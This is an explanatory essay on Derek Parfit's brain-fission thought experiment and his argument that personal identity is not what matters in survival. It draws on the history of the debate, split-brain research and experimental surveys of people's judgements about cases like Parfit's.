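# Parfit's fission case and the claim that identity is not what matters in survival

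## Where the fission case came from and the terms it needs

Personal identity is the branch of metaphysics that asks what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another time. In a thought experiment that has shaped the subject since the late 1960s, a surgeon removes a man's brain, divides it, and puts each half into a different body. Two people wake up, and both have the man's character and seem to remember his life. David Wiggins (1967) described this operation, which philosophers call fission or division, in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*. The case became famous when Derek Parfit (1971) concluded from it, in *Personal Identity*, that a relation other than identity gives people reason to care about surviving.

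The identity in question is numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, as distinct from qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly like it was yesterday, but it is the same ball. Similarly, people who say that a friend is no longer the same person since his accident mean that he is numerically the same man with a different character. Someone who wonders whether she will be alive next year is wondering about numerical identity.

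Numerical identity is transitive. If Bertie is Russell, and Russell is the man who wrote *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie is the man who wrote it. Identity is also one-one, which means that nothing can be identical with two different things. Suppose the man on the operating table were identical with both people who wake up. Identity is symmetric (if A is B, then B is A), so the person in the left-hand bed would be the original man, and the original man would be the person in the right-hand bed. By transitivity, the person on the left would be the person on the right, but they are two different people.

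### From Locke to Wiggins

The problem raised by fission is older than the surgical thought experiment. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. Wiggins's *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* opens with this definition. Locke inferred that a person reaches back as far as their consciousness does, and by consciousness of the past he roughly meant memory. On his view, if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with the memory of the prince's life, the person in that body would be the prince. Thomas Reid attacked this doctrine in his 1785 *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*. Locke thought nobody could show that one consciousness cannot pass between thinking beings. Reid objected that if it can, "two or twenty intelligent beings may be the same person" (quoted in Speaks 2006,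 *Thomas Reid on personal identity*), which he considered absurd. His wording fits a consciousness that passes along a series of beings better than one that arrives in several at once, so it is not quite fission, but it already raises the objection that Locke's test can pick out too many people.

In a paper of 1956–57, reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (1973), Bernard Williams described a case with two simultaneous candidates for being the same earlier person. Charles wakes up with a new character and new apparent memories, and everything he claims to remember that historians can check fits the life of Guy Fawkes, the gunpowder plotter of 1605. Williams pointed out that if this could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same moment to his brother Robert. They cannot both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once and Charles would be Robert. There is also no ground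 for choosing one brother over the other. The best description is that each has somehow become like Fawkes and knows about his life. If only Charles changes, his relation to Fawkes is the same as before, so the same description should apply and Charles is not Fawkes in that case either. Williams concluded that nobody can be the same person without having the same body.

Williams conceded that this was not a proof, since an opponent could answer that the number of candidates makes the difference. In a 1960 reply to Robert Coburn, he put the principle more sharply, saying that a relation one thing can bear to many cannot be a criterion of identity. This raised a problem for his own bodily criterion, because a man might split like an amoeba, leaving two bodies continuous with one. Williams answered that applying the bodily criterion means tracing a thing's history, and that anyone who traced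 it fully would discover the split, whereas checking Charles's memories against Fawkes's life would never reveal Robert. This is a fair point about how people find things out, but it does less to explain what identity consists in. Williams was also inclined to say that after a split neither product is, strictly speaking, continuous with the original.

Charles's knowledge of Fawkes has no explanation, so it is easy to attribute to clairvoyance. Sydney Shoemaker ruled out that explanation in 1963 with a case in which a surgeon removes the brains of two patients, Brown and Robinson, to operate on tumours, and an assistant puts Brown's brain into Robinson's head. The resulting man, "Brownson", recognises Brown's wife, recounts Brown's past as his own and behaves as Brown did. Shoemaker thought most people would be inclined to say that he is Brown. In *Brown-Brownson revisited*, Shoemaker (2004)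 described the case as an updated version of Locke's prince and cobbler, with a brain transplant in place of the transfer of a soul.

Wiggins accepted that Brownson is Brown and asked what principle people then use to follow a person through time. He proposed that they follow whatever carries a person's characteristic functions, including memory, and that as a matter of scientific fact this is the brain. Any such principle has to meet a formal condition: it must never lead from one thing to each of two distinct things. Wiggins tested his proposal by imagining Brown's brain divided. The halves of a real brain differ in ability, but he thought it easy to imagine them equal. In his case, the two resulting people, Brown I and Brown II, are therefore equally intelligent, equally at home in their new bodies, and claim to remember exactly the same things. The principle fails the condition because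 it leads from Brown to both of them.

Wiggins concluded from this that "person" should be defined so that everything causally necessary and sufficient for a person's functioning must carry on in a single organised parcel, with no self-sufficient part going off on its own. This makes it logically impossible for a person to split. For people who did divide, he allowed a secondary use of "same person", modelled on the way all Cox's Orange Pippin apple trees descend by grafting from one original tree. He thought only this secondary use was correct even if the surgeon destroyed one half of the brain and transplanted the other, because the surviving half would go through exactly what it does in the double transplant. Parfit starts from the opposite judgement, that a man could survive the transplant of half his brain. In 1984 he retold the story as My Division, in which the halves of his own brain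 go into the bodies of his two brothers.

### Connectedness and continuity

Before asking who survives such an operation, we need a better psychological relation than Locke's, which relies on memory alone. Reid showed the problem with the case of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so by transitivity the general is the boy. But the same test implies that the general is not the boy, because he doesn't remember the flogging.

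Parfit repaired the theory by separating two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as those between a memory and the experience remembered, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief, desire or trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of links between two days or only one. It is strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in nearly every actual life. Parfit admitted that no exact threshold is plausible, so "half" is best read as a convenient place to draw a line. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

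Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in nearly every actual life 2,000 direct links hold over each day, so that 1,000 are enough for strong connectedness. Ines, who is fifty, has 1,800 links to herself yesterday and 60 to herself on a given day twenty years ago. She is strongly connected to herself yesterday and barely connected to herself at thirty. But on each of the roughly 7,300 days in between, she had 1,800 links to the day before, and these form an unbroken chain. She is therefore psychologically continuous with herself at thirty, just as she is with herself yesterday. Reid's general is continuous with the schoolboy in the same way. If an illness one night had left Ines with only 400 links to the day before, the chain would have broken there, because 400 links are too few for strong connectedness.

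Strong connectedness is not transitive, as Ines's case shows, so identity cannot consist in it. Continuity is transitive, so identity might consist in that. Parfit added in a 1971 footnote that a chain of continuity must run in one direction through time, which is important for fission. Without that rule, one could trace a chain back from Brown I to Brown and then forward to Brown II, and the two products would count as continuous with each other. With the rule, each is continuous with Brown but not with the other. Philosophers call this pattern branching, and identity cannot have it.

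### The two criteria and Relation R

Most of the argument about fission takes place between two accounts of what a person's identity over time consists in. Parfit's versions come to this:

- **The Physical Criterion.** A person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if enough of the earlier person's brain to support a living person still exists and is now the later person's brain, and this physical continuity has not branched.
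- **The Psychological Criterion.** A person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the later person is psychologically continuous with the earlier one, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

Each criterion also includes the claim that identity *just consists in* facts of these kinds. Views differ on which causes are of the right kind. The narrowest view allows only the normal cause, which involves the persistence of the brain, and the widest allows any cause.

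The Psychological Criterion bans branching because of cases like Wiggins's. Without the ban, Brown I and Brown II would both satisfy the criterion, so each would be Brown and the same person as the other. With the ban, neither is Brown. Parfit had answered Williams in 1971 by arguing that psychological continuity can hold between one person and two, but *non-branching* psychological continuity cannot, and so it passes Williams's logical test. If Charles really were continuous with Fawkes, and a causal connection supported that continuity, he would be Fawkes so long as Robert was not also continuous with Fawkes. Williams had anticipated this kind of reply, and had said that a criterion is unsatisfactory if only an arbitrary proviso stops it from picking out two people.

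Relation R is Parfit's name for psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause. Its definition doesn't mention branching. This makes no difference in ordinary life, where each person bears Relation R to only one person at any later time, but in the fission case Brown bears it to two. On the psychological view, identity is roughly Relation R without branching, so the fission case lets a philosopher ask whether anything worth caring about is lost when Relation R branches.

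### Reductionism and its rivals

The two criteria are both forms of reductionism, the view that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about a brain, a body and a series of connected mental events. Reductionists may add that these facts could be described impersonally, without presupposing who the person is or even asserting that the person exists. They still accept that people exist. Parfit compares people to nations such as France, which exists, but not as something apart from its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. A reductionist who is also a physicalist, holding that every mental event is physical, need not choose the Physical Criterion and can consistently hold that psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person over time.

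Non-reductionists think this account leaves something out. On the best-known version of their view, which Parfit associates with Descartes, a person is a separately existing entity, a soul or pure ego, distinct from brain, body and experiences. What Parfit calls the Further Fact View posits no such entity but still holds that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. Parfit believes this view cannot be defended without returning to separately existing entities.

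Suppose the members of a club stop meeting, and years later some of them start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the old club or a new one just like it? If no rule or law settles the matter, there may be no answer, yet someone who knows who met, when, and under what rules knows everything there is to know about the case. Parfit calls such a question empty because its possible answers describe the same outcome in different words. A reductionist can say that "Will that person be me?" is sometimes empty too, though most people find this very hard to believe about themselves.

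### Butler's charge and quasi-memory

Bishop Joseph Butler objected that Locke's account is circular, because consciousness of one's identity presupposes that identity and so cannot constitute it. Reid endorsed the objection, which threatens every psychological account of identity. If people can remember only their *own* experiences, then saying that the general remembers capturing the standard already implies that he is the man who captured it. Fission sharpens the problem. If neither Brown I nor Brown II is Brown, then strictly speaking neither remembers Brown's life, and we need another word for what they have.

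Parfit's answer uses quasi-memory, a concept wider than memory that he took from Shoemaker. A person has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, *someone* did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right kind of way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own past. The causal condition also deals with an older objection from Isaac Watts, who asked whether the emperor Domitian would really be Romulus if vanity persuaded him that he had built Rome. He would not, because nothing Romulus did would have caused his belief.

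To show that quasi-memory of another person's experience makes sense, Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember walking across a square in Venice and seeing forked lightning strike both a church's bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tug. She asks Paul, who remembers the event well and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude that she knows, from the inside, how the lightning looked to Paul, rather than dismiss the apparent memory as a delusion. It may seem to her that she was the one watching, but she can reject that belief and keep the rest.

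The Psychological Criterion can now be stated in terms of overlapping chains of quasi-memory instead of memory, together with the other direct links. Having a few of Paul's memories does not make Jane Paul, because the criterion requires strong connectedness from each day to the next. Quasi-memory also gives the people who result from fission a way to describe their past that they lacked. If someone asks Brown I whether he has heard a piece of music before, he can say that he quasi-remembers hearing it but is unsure whether he or Brown heard it. Parfit applies the same idea to intention. Before the operation, Brown could quasi-intend to continue his career as one of the resulting people and to try something new as the other.

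This shows that the definition is not circular. Butler may have meant something else, though, and Reid certainly did when he wrote that his memory testified that a thing was "done by me who now remember it". On this reading, memory makes a person directly aware of a persisting self that is separate from brain, body and experiences. Jane's case shows that such testimony could be false, but fallible testimony can still be evidence. Parfit replies that he has no such awareness and assumes that he is not unusual, though he grants that the point cannot be argued.

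## What happens to a person who divides

In My Division, Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body and his brothers' brains have suffered fatal injuries. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each believes that he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life, and has Parfit's character and a very similar body.

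Two simpler cases support the idea that someone could survive an operation of this kind. In the first, surgeons move Parfit's whole brain into the body of a twin whose own brain is beyond saving. Parfit thinks he would clearly be the person who wakes up. Someone who receives a donor's heart survives as the recipient, and he sees receiving a new skull and body as the limiting case of receiving a new heart, lungs and limbs. In the second, a stroke or injury disables one hemisphere. Parfit reports that many people have survived this, though they may need to relearn things such as adult speech. He infers that he would survive if surgeons transplanted half of his brain and destroyed the rest. He also stipulates that each of his hemispheres has the full range of abilities, so neither of the resulting people has to relearn anything.

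### The animalist objection

Animalists hold that each of us is an organism, a human animal, and so deny that a person goes with the transplanted brain. Eric Olson, one of the best-known defenders of this view, compares moving a cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) to moving a liver. In both cases, surgeons move an organ from one animal to another. On this view, the first animal stays behind, still breathing if its brain stem works, and the man who wakes up is the twin, who now has a new organ and many false memories.

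Animalists, who hold that each of us is a human animal, argue mainly that denying this would leave too many thinkers. There is a human animal wherever you are, and it has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If you are not that animal, two beings are thinking your thoughts, and it is hard to see how you could know which of them you are. Parfit replied in a 2012 article, *We Are Not Human Beings*, that an animal thinks only in the sense that it has a part that does the thinking, and that the person is that conscious, controlling part. There is then only one thinker in the strict sense, and it goes where the brain goes. Oddly, this means that a person is, strictly speaking, smaller and lighter than the animal other people see. But it fits what most people would expect to happen to them in a brain transplant, an expectation that animalists have to explain away.

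Animalism is less of an obstacle to the fission argument than it looks. Parfit supposes that the surgeons divide the lower brain as well. Some animalists, such as Peter van Inwagen, think a living detached brain is the animal itself, reduced to a brain, so they have to say what happens when an animal divides. Olson allows that what people have reason to care about may go with the cerebrum even when identity does not, which concedes much of Parfit's claim.

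### Split brains and impossible operations

Parfit expects that nobody will ever be able to divide the lower brain without impairing it. He thinks this does not undermine the thought experiment, because the impossibility is merely technical. It would have mattered if a person's consciousness could not divide into two streams, since that might have supported the view that we are indivisible Cartesian Egos. Parfit adds that Einstein's example shows how useful an impossible thought experiment can be.

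Some philosophers, including Kathleen Wilkes, distrust science-fiction cases altogether. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri explain the worry with an analogy: someone who wants to know what makes a heart a heart should consult an anatomy textbook. A common defence is that such cases reveal what people believe about themselves. Parfit also wanted them to help decide what we really are, and for this he relied on something he thought had actually happened.

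Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres. Parfit took the studies of these split-brain patients to show that one stream of consciousness had become two. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a classic example in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. A patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, receives only the word on the right, so the patient reports only "dog". But the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire.

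*Split brain* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) challenged the textbook account. Its two patients could not compare things across the two halves of the visual field, but they could respond to something in either half with either hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) instead defended cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up signals from the other's behaviour. This explanation would not require a single conscious controller.

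Three newer patients, tested by Bekir and colleagues, look more like the classic ones. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in each of them. One, TJ, wore a blindfold and used her thumb to show where an experimenter had touched her fingers. She was right in 26 of 26 trials when she answered with the touched hand, but in only 4 of 30, no better than guessing, when she answered with the other. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there. The other two patients also failed to carry touch from one hand to the other, but one did only eight trials and the other only three. One of these two, however, could follow spoken instructions with either hand.

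The dispute continued in March 2026 at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, where Edward de Haan argued that split-brain patients may still be one conscious agent. In his patients, the way they responded made no difference, even on trials where they were highly confident. Michael Miller reported that some of the newer patients showed no sign of unified control when they did Pinto's task with eye tracking.

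These results support Parfit's belief that a complete cut divides much of what a patient perceives and does. They don't establish two streams of consciousness, because a hemisphere that cannot speak might register a touch without anyone feeling it. My Division doesn't depend on whether split-brain patients have two streams, because the brothers would share neither the deeper brain connections nor the cues passing through one body that might unify such a patient. If de Haan is right, Parfit no longer has a real example of divided consciousness and has to rely on the evidence that a person can survive with one hemisphere.

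### Four answers

Parfit considers four possibilities for what happens to him: he does not survive, he survives as one of the two people, he survives as the other, or he survives as both. He starts from the natural assumption that identity is what matters.

If identity is what matters in survival, and the person who divides is neither of the two resulting people, then the operation is about as bad for him as death. But he would have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. The second transplant takes nothing away from the first, so Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"

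If he is only one of the two resulting people, something must make him that one. But the halves of his brain are exactly alike, and the two people are exactly alike at first. Carrying out the operation would not reveal which one he is. Even if he woke up as the man on the left, he could not trust his conviction that he had survived, because he would know that the man on the right was equally convinced.

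Surviving as both could mean that the two people are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't dismiss this, because of a milder case called the Physics Exam. He imagines that he has fifteen minutes left in an exam and can think of two ways to tackle the last question. He can disconnect his hemispheres by raising an eyebrow, so he works on one calculation in each half of his mind, then reunites the halves and writes out the better result. While his mind is divided, each stream of consciousness contains only one of the calculations. It is still natural to say that one person took the exam, since there was only one body and the mind was soon reunited.

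My Division has neither of these features. The two people could live at opposite ends of the Earth, change in appearance, forget a good deal and meet years later without recognising each other. If they played tennis, we would have to say that one person was playing against himself and that, in each half of his mind, he mistook his opponent for someone else. Parfit thinks this cannot be true, given what we mean by "person".

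Another suggestion is that the two are different people who together make up Parfit, as the Pope's three crowns form one crown. Parfit asks what would happen if they fought a duel. On this view there would be a third combatant, made up of the other two and fighting on both sides, and a fatal shot might count as both murder and suicide. This third person would have no mental life apart from theirs, so it is simpler to say that there are two people. Nor can each of them have been Parfit before the operation if neither is Parfit afterwards. If each was Parfit, whatever happened to him happened to them, so if he has ceased to exist, so have they. David Lewis instead proposed that two people had shared Parfit's body all along.

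### What people say about Derek

Parfit rejects the answer that the person survives as both people because he thinks it distorts our concept of a person. In 2018, Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary judgements support this. In one experiment, 101 people read about Derek, who has a healthy brain in a wasting body. In one version, doctors put half of his brain into a new body and keep the other half in a tank as a backup. In the other, they put each half into a new body, and Derek's wife hugs one of the resulting people while his mother hugs the other. Of the participants who read about two new bodies, 73% said the best description was that Derek hugged both women. When asked where Derek was, 51% of this group placed him in both recovery rooms, compared with 6% of those who read the other version. When the two-body group was asked whether both women were hugging the same person who had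 just had the operation, the average answer was 3.82 on a six-point scale, which was not reliably above the midpoint.

Support was stronger in an experiment in which 154 people considered a machine that scans Derek and sends him to two planets at once. After a stay of a second, an hour or a week, one figure collects his shirt and the other collects his trousers. Eighty-two percent of participants agreed at least somewhat that the same person had retrieved both.

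This answer is consistent with the logic of identity. Someone who thinks that the man on Venus is the man on Mars believes in one person with two bodies, the view Parfit used the tennis players to discredit. But the stories are closer to the Physics Exam than to the tennis case, because the separation is short and both figures then go back to the machine. People who accept that Derek is one person with two bodies for a week might still be reluctant to say the same of two strangers playing tennis.

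De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubt that people really represent one person as two. In one of their experiments, participants imagined scientists making a perfect copy of them. When the original stayed alive and the story did not describe the copy's point of view, 87% identified with the original alone and 13% with both. When the original disappeared and left two equal successors, "both" was the most common answer. It fell only from 62% to 57% when the question changed from who Derek was to who could get into bed with his wife. (De Freitas and Rips attribute to Parfit the view that both products are identical with the original, but he rejected it.)

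In another experiment they asked people to imagine being in two houses at once. Only 26% said they had felt like two consciousnesses. The others had imagined a single consciousness, such as one watching both scenes on a split screen. This result may only show a limit of imagination. A person taking the Physics Exam could not experience both calculations in one stream either, but both would still be theirs.

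People are less willing to answer "both" when the successors differ. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, had participants imagine an accident that divided their body, personality, memory, friends and possessions between two people. In the first of two studies, only a minority thought they would be two people afterwards, and agreement with this idea was lower when one successor received both memory and personality. The experiments weaken Parfit's appeal to our concept of a person in cases where the successors are equal and only briefly separated, but they give less reason to doubt what he says about the tennis players.

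### An empty question

If none of the four answers seems right, a Cartesian can say that one of them may still be true, though nobody can find out which. If Parfit is really an Ego, that Ego might wake up in one of the two bodies, perhaps at random. But neither the resulting people nor anyone else could know which body it was in, or whether it had survived at all. There could still be a fact about what happened to it, but Egos would then have no connection with anything that people can observe or introspect.

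A Cartesian could avoid this problem by predicting that only the person with the Ego would be psychologically continuous with Parfit. Observers could then tell who had survived. Parfit thought split-brain patients had refuted this prediction, because both of their streams of consciousness continued the original one, but that refutation has been less secure since 2017.

Parfit also argues that Egos don't explain why experiences belong together in one stream of consciousness. During the Physics Exam, one stream might include a thought about a calculation, a feeling of writer's cramp and the sound of a neighbour's pen. We cannot explain why these experiences belong together by saying that they are all Parfit's, because the experiences in the other stream are his too. On his view, they belong together because there is a single state of awareness of all of them.

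A reductionist can say that there will be two people, each with half of Parfit's brain and each fully psychologically continuous with him, and that anyone who knows this knows everything that happens. On this view, the four answers are just different descriptions of the same outcome. Parfit compares the case to the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881. A historian with enough detail about the split could know exactly what happened without deciding whether the party ceased to exist or carried on as one of the two new parties.

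Some empty questions have no answer because any answer would be arbitrary, but others have a best description, which we can call the answer even though it adds no new fact. Parfit thinks division has a best description, which is that neither of the resulting people will be him. Both criteria of identity give this result because they rule out branching, and picking one of the two people would be arbitrary.

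In 1971 Parfit had used the case differently, to attack the belief that every question about personal identity must have a true answer. *Fission and Personal Identity Over Time* (Merricks, 1997) quotes the three options he gave then, which count survival as one or the other person as a single option. He proposed giving up the language of identity and saying that he survives as two people without being either of them. By 1984 he was willing to say that neither would be him and that he was about to die. He also accepted that division does not show that identity can be indeterminate. But in *The indeterminacy of identity* (1993), he treated the question as indeterminate and "neither" as perhaps the most convenient description.

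### The Combined Spectrum

In 1984 Parfit gave a separate argument that identity can be indeterminate, which he called the Combined Spectrum. He imagines a range of operations. At the near end, scientists do nothing, and he wakes up as usual. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. Each further case replaces more cells, so the person who wakes up has fewer of his memories and traits and more of hers. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and make an exact copy of Garbo out of new matter, and the person who wakes up is plainly not Parfit.

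If there is always an answer to whether he survives, then somewhere in the range he must survive in one case and not in the next, even though the two differ by only a few cells. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, because nobody could ever discover where the line was and a few cells seem too small a difference to separate life from death. He concludes that in the central cases the question "Will that person be me?" is empty and has no answer. This counts against non-reductionists who think identity must always hold completely or not at all.

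The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Some philosophers answer that there is a sharp line, but we cannot know where it is. They could say the same about Parfit and Garbo, but this would do little to support belief in Egos. If the way people use the phrase "same person" fixes the line, its location is not a deep fact about anyone's survival.

At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, Christof Koch defended a similarly sharp line between one mind and two. He infers it from integrated information theory, which links consciousness to the causal integration of a physical system. On his view, as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres at some point turns one mind into two.

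Koch cites a patient, BT, who kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of disconnection in him on any task. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, also reports brain scans showing widespread links between the hemispheres in patients with partial cuts and severe disruption after complete ones. These findings fit Koch's prediction, but they would also fit a gradual change somewhere in the last centimetre. An earlier patient, JKN, may have kept less of the corpus callosum than BT and showed disconnection on some tasks but not others, which looks more like a gradual change. However, JKN probably took the tests within a year of surgery, when the brain may have had little time to reorganise.

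## Why division is said to be as good as survival

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks his division would be about as good as ordinary survival. If identity is what matters, and neither of the resulting people will be him, he should dread division almost as much as death. He calls this reaction irrational, so he gives up the assumption that identity is what matters. By "what matters" he means the relation to a future person that gives someone reason for the special concern people normally feel for their own future. This relation need not make that future good, since people have as much reason to be concerned about a painful year ahead as about a pleasant one.

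His argument has six steps:

1. If surgeons transplanted half of Parfit's brain and destroyed the other half, he would be the person who woke up. His relation to that person would therefore contain what matters.
2. In My Division, his relation to each resulting person is in itself exactly the same, since a second success removes nothing from it.
3. Whether a relation contains what matters depends on what it is like in itself, whatever happens to other people.
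4. So his relation to each of the two people contains what matters.
5. This relation is not identity, because he cannot be both people and nothing could make him one rather than the other.
6. So identity is not what matters.

Parfit compares someone who regards division as nearly as bad as death to someone who hears of a drug that would double her remaining years and thinks that taking it would kill her. The only difference with division is that the extra years run at the same time as the others. A person can lose their identity by dying or by dividing, but to treat these as the same is "to confuse two with zero".

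In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit adds an analogy. In an imaginary community, every couple has twins and no other children, and a child whose twin dies suffers psychological damage. People there believe it is very important for a child to have a twin. Then some couples start having triplets. These children have no twin, but only because each has two siblings. Their parents have no reason to be upset, because the important thing is having at least one sibling.

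Parfit allows that someone might rank division slightly below ordinary survival. Each resulting person would have to live with the uncanny fact that someone else is, at first, exactly like him. If Parfit's greatest wish was to write a certain book, both would want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. The woman he loves might love them both, but she could not give each her undivided attention. Someone might also rank division slightly higher, because it doubles the years of life and lets a person who wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher pursue both careers. Division would help someone torn between a duty and a temptation less, because whoever was meant to do the duty would feel the temptation too.

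A critic might reply that Parfit's ambition is to be a novelist *himself*, which someone else's novels cannot fulfil. Parfit answers that, unless people are something like Cartesian Egos, calling the novelist "me" only redescribes the same outcome, so the choice of description cannot decide whether the ambition has been fulfilled.

### Identity as Relation R plus uniqueness

Identity has one feature that Relation R lacks, which is that it holds between a person and only one future person. Someone could accept everything Parfit says about brains and memories and still insist that this feature is what matters. Parfit puts the point in a formula:

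PI = R + U

Here PI is personal identity, R is Relation R, and U is the fact that R holds uniquely. If identity has value, there are four possibilities:

- R has no value without U.
- R has some value without U, and U adds to it.
- U makes no difference to the value of R.
- U reduces the value of R, but not to nothing, since R and U together make up identity.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ordinary survival is worth 100. Being R-related to one of the two people after division would be worth 0 on the first possibility, perhaps 95 on the second, 100 on the third and perhaps 105 on the fourth. The formula is compatible with all of these, and also with a version of the second possibility on which R alone is worth only 5. To rule out the low numbers, Parfit needs the premise that "what matters most must be the intrinsic nature of this relation". His relation to either person has the same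 intrinsic nature whether or not he is also R-related to someone else.

The premise would be false as a general claim about value. The only known copy of a book may lose much of its value when a second copy turns up, even though the first has not changed. Parfit therefore has to show that concern for one's own future is unlike a collector's interest in rarity.

Some philosophers agree that identity is not what matters but still think that at most one future person can preserve what matters. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, calls this position Parfitian singularism and collects several reasons for it. Raymond Martin thinks people can hardly project themselves into a future with two candidates. Another reason, inspired by Christine Korsgaard's work, is that rational planning presupposes one unified future self. Susan Wolf points to practical problems such as dividing a person's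 property and obligations between two successors.

The problems Wolf raises are real, but they resemble Parfit's example of two people who want to write the same book, and they don't make division anything like death. Planning is less difficult than it seems, because Parfit could form a separate quasi-intention for each person and both would inherit them. Martin's reason is more fundamental. Parfit could not imagine living both lives in a single stream of consciousness, but he could imagine each life in turn, and each person would later quasi-remember having looked forward to his own life.

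### Two wings of a hospital

Williams proposed two requirements for a criterion of identity. First, whether a future person is me can depend only on the intrinsic features of my relation to that person, not on what happens to other people. Second, because identity is so significant, it cannot depend on a trivial fact.

Parfit tests these requirements with a version of My Division in which a surgeon divides his brain and the halves go to different wings of a hospital, one to his brother Jack and the other to his brother Bill. The transplant into Jack's body succeeds, but someone drops the other half on a concrete floor. According to the Physical Criterion, Parfit wakes up in Jack's body, but he would have woken up in neither body if both transplants had succeeded. On this criterion, his survival depends on what happens in the other wing, which violates the first requirement. It also violates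 the second, because the fate of the other half is trivial for him compared with the survival of the half in Jack's body. The surgeon divides the brain in both versions, so the division cannot explain why Parfit survives in only one. The Psychological Criterion has the same problem because it also requires that there be no branching.

One way to meet the first requirement is to say that a future person is Parfit if and only if that person is alive and has *more than half* of Parfit's brain. Two people could never both meet this condition. But someone with exactly half of his brain and someone with a few more cells might be equally continuous with him psychologically, so identity would again depend on something trivial. Another problem is that people whose injuries disable more than half of the brain without affecting their mental life would, on this criterion, cease to exist and be replaced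 by new people exactly like them.

Parfit concludes that no plausible criterion of identity meets both requirements. He thinks they are easy to meet when applied to what matters instead. Parfit's relation to the person in Jack's body contains what matters, whatever happens to Bill, and if Relation R failed to hold, there would be a deep difference in the facts.

Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, argues that identity often depends on outside facts. In the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, builders gradually replace a ship's planks, and someone uses the old planks to build a second ship. Most people say the repaired ship is the original. But if the builders had never put in new planks, the ship rebuilt from the old ones would have been the original. Similarly, whether a woman is a widow depends on what has happened to someone else.

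If Garrett is right, Parfit's criteria can withstand Williams's objection, but it doesn't follow that concern for one's future should depend on outside facts too. Someone who thinks identity is what matters has to say that, before the operation, Parfit has a strong reason to hope somebody drops the other half of his brain. I doubt many people in his place would hope for this, and that reaction is better evidence for Parfit's premise than the formula is.

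### Whether Parfit assumes his conclusion

Lewis had attributed a shorter argument to Parfit. It starts from the claim that Relation R is what matters, adds that R and identity have different logical properties, and concludes that identity is not what matters. Brueckner (1993), in *Parfit on what matters in survival*, objected that Parfit was not entitled to this starting point, because it was part of what he wanted to prove. Parfit replied that he had not assumed it, and restated the argument without mentioning R:

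1. I would not be identical to both of the people who wake up.
2. Each of them would stand to me in a relation that contains what matters.
3. So identity cannot be what matters.

The second premise rests on the comparison with a single transplant. People can accept this premise even if they think that R matters only when it has its normal cause, or that R does not matter at all. Peter Unger, for example, thinks that what matters is the survival of enough of the brain to support minimal psychological functioning. Each of the resulting people would have enough of the brain for that, though Unger thinks that division also involves a regrettable "loss of focus". Because each resulting person in My Division has part of the original brain, the restated argument does not show that R is what matters.

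Brueckner also questioned the role of indeterminacy in the argument. Parfit answered that the argument works whether it is determinately true that he would be neither of the resulting people or merely not determinately true that he would be either. He relied on the second, weaker claim because he thought "neither" is the best description only if identity is not what matters, so assuming it at this stage would beg the question.

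Jens Johansson found a gap in this argument. Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, explains the gap by distinguishing two versions of the view that identity matters. On the strong version, Parfit has reason for special concern about a particular future person if and only if he is that person. My Division refutes this version if he has reason for such concern about both resulting people. On the weak version, he has reason for such concern about someone's well-being at a future time if and only if he is identical with *somebody* alive at that time. The weak version could still be true if he is one of the two people but it is indeterminate which.

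Gustafsson closes the gap by supposing that the person with the left half of the brain, Lefty, outlives the other, Righty. Before the operation, Parfit had reason for special concern about Lefty at a time after Righty's death. He would have had that reason if the right half had been destroyed, and Righty's temporary survival does not weaken it. On the weak version, Parfit must therefore be identical with someone alive at that later time, and with Righty dead, that can only be Lefty. But then he was Lefty all along and never Righty, although he was related to both in exactly the same way. Lefty might outlive Righty by only a few moments after decades of life, which is hardly enough to make Parfit one of them rather than the other.

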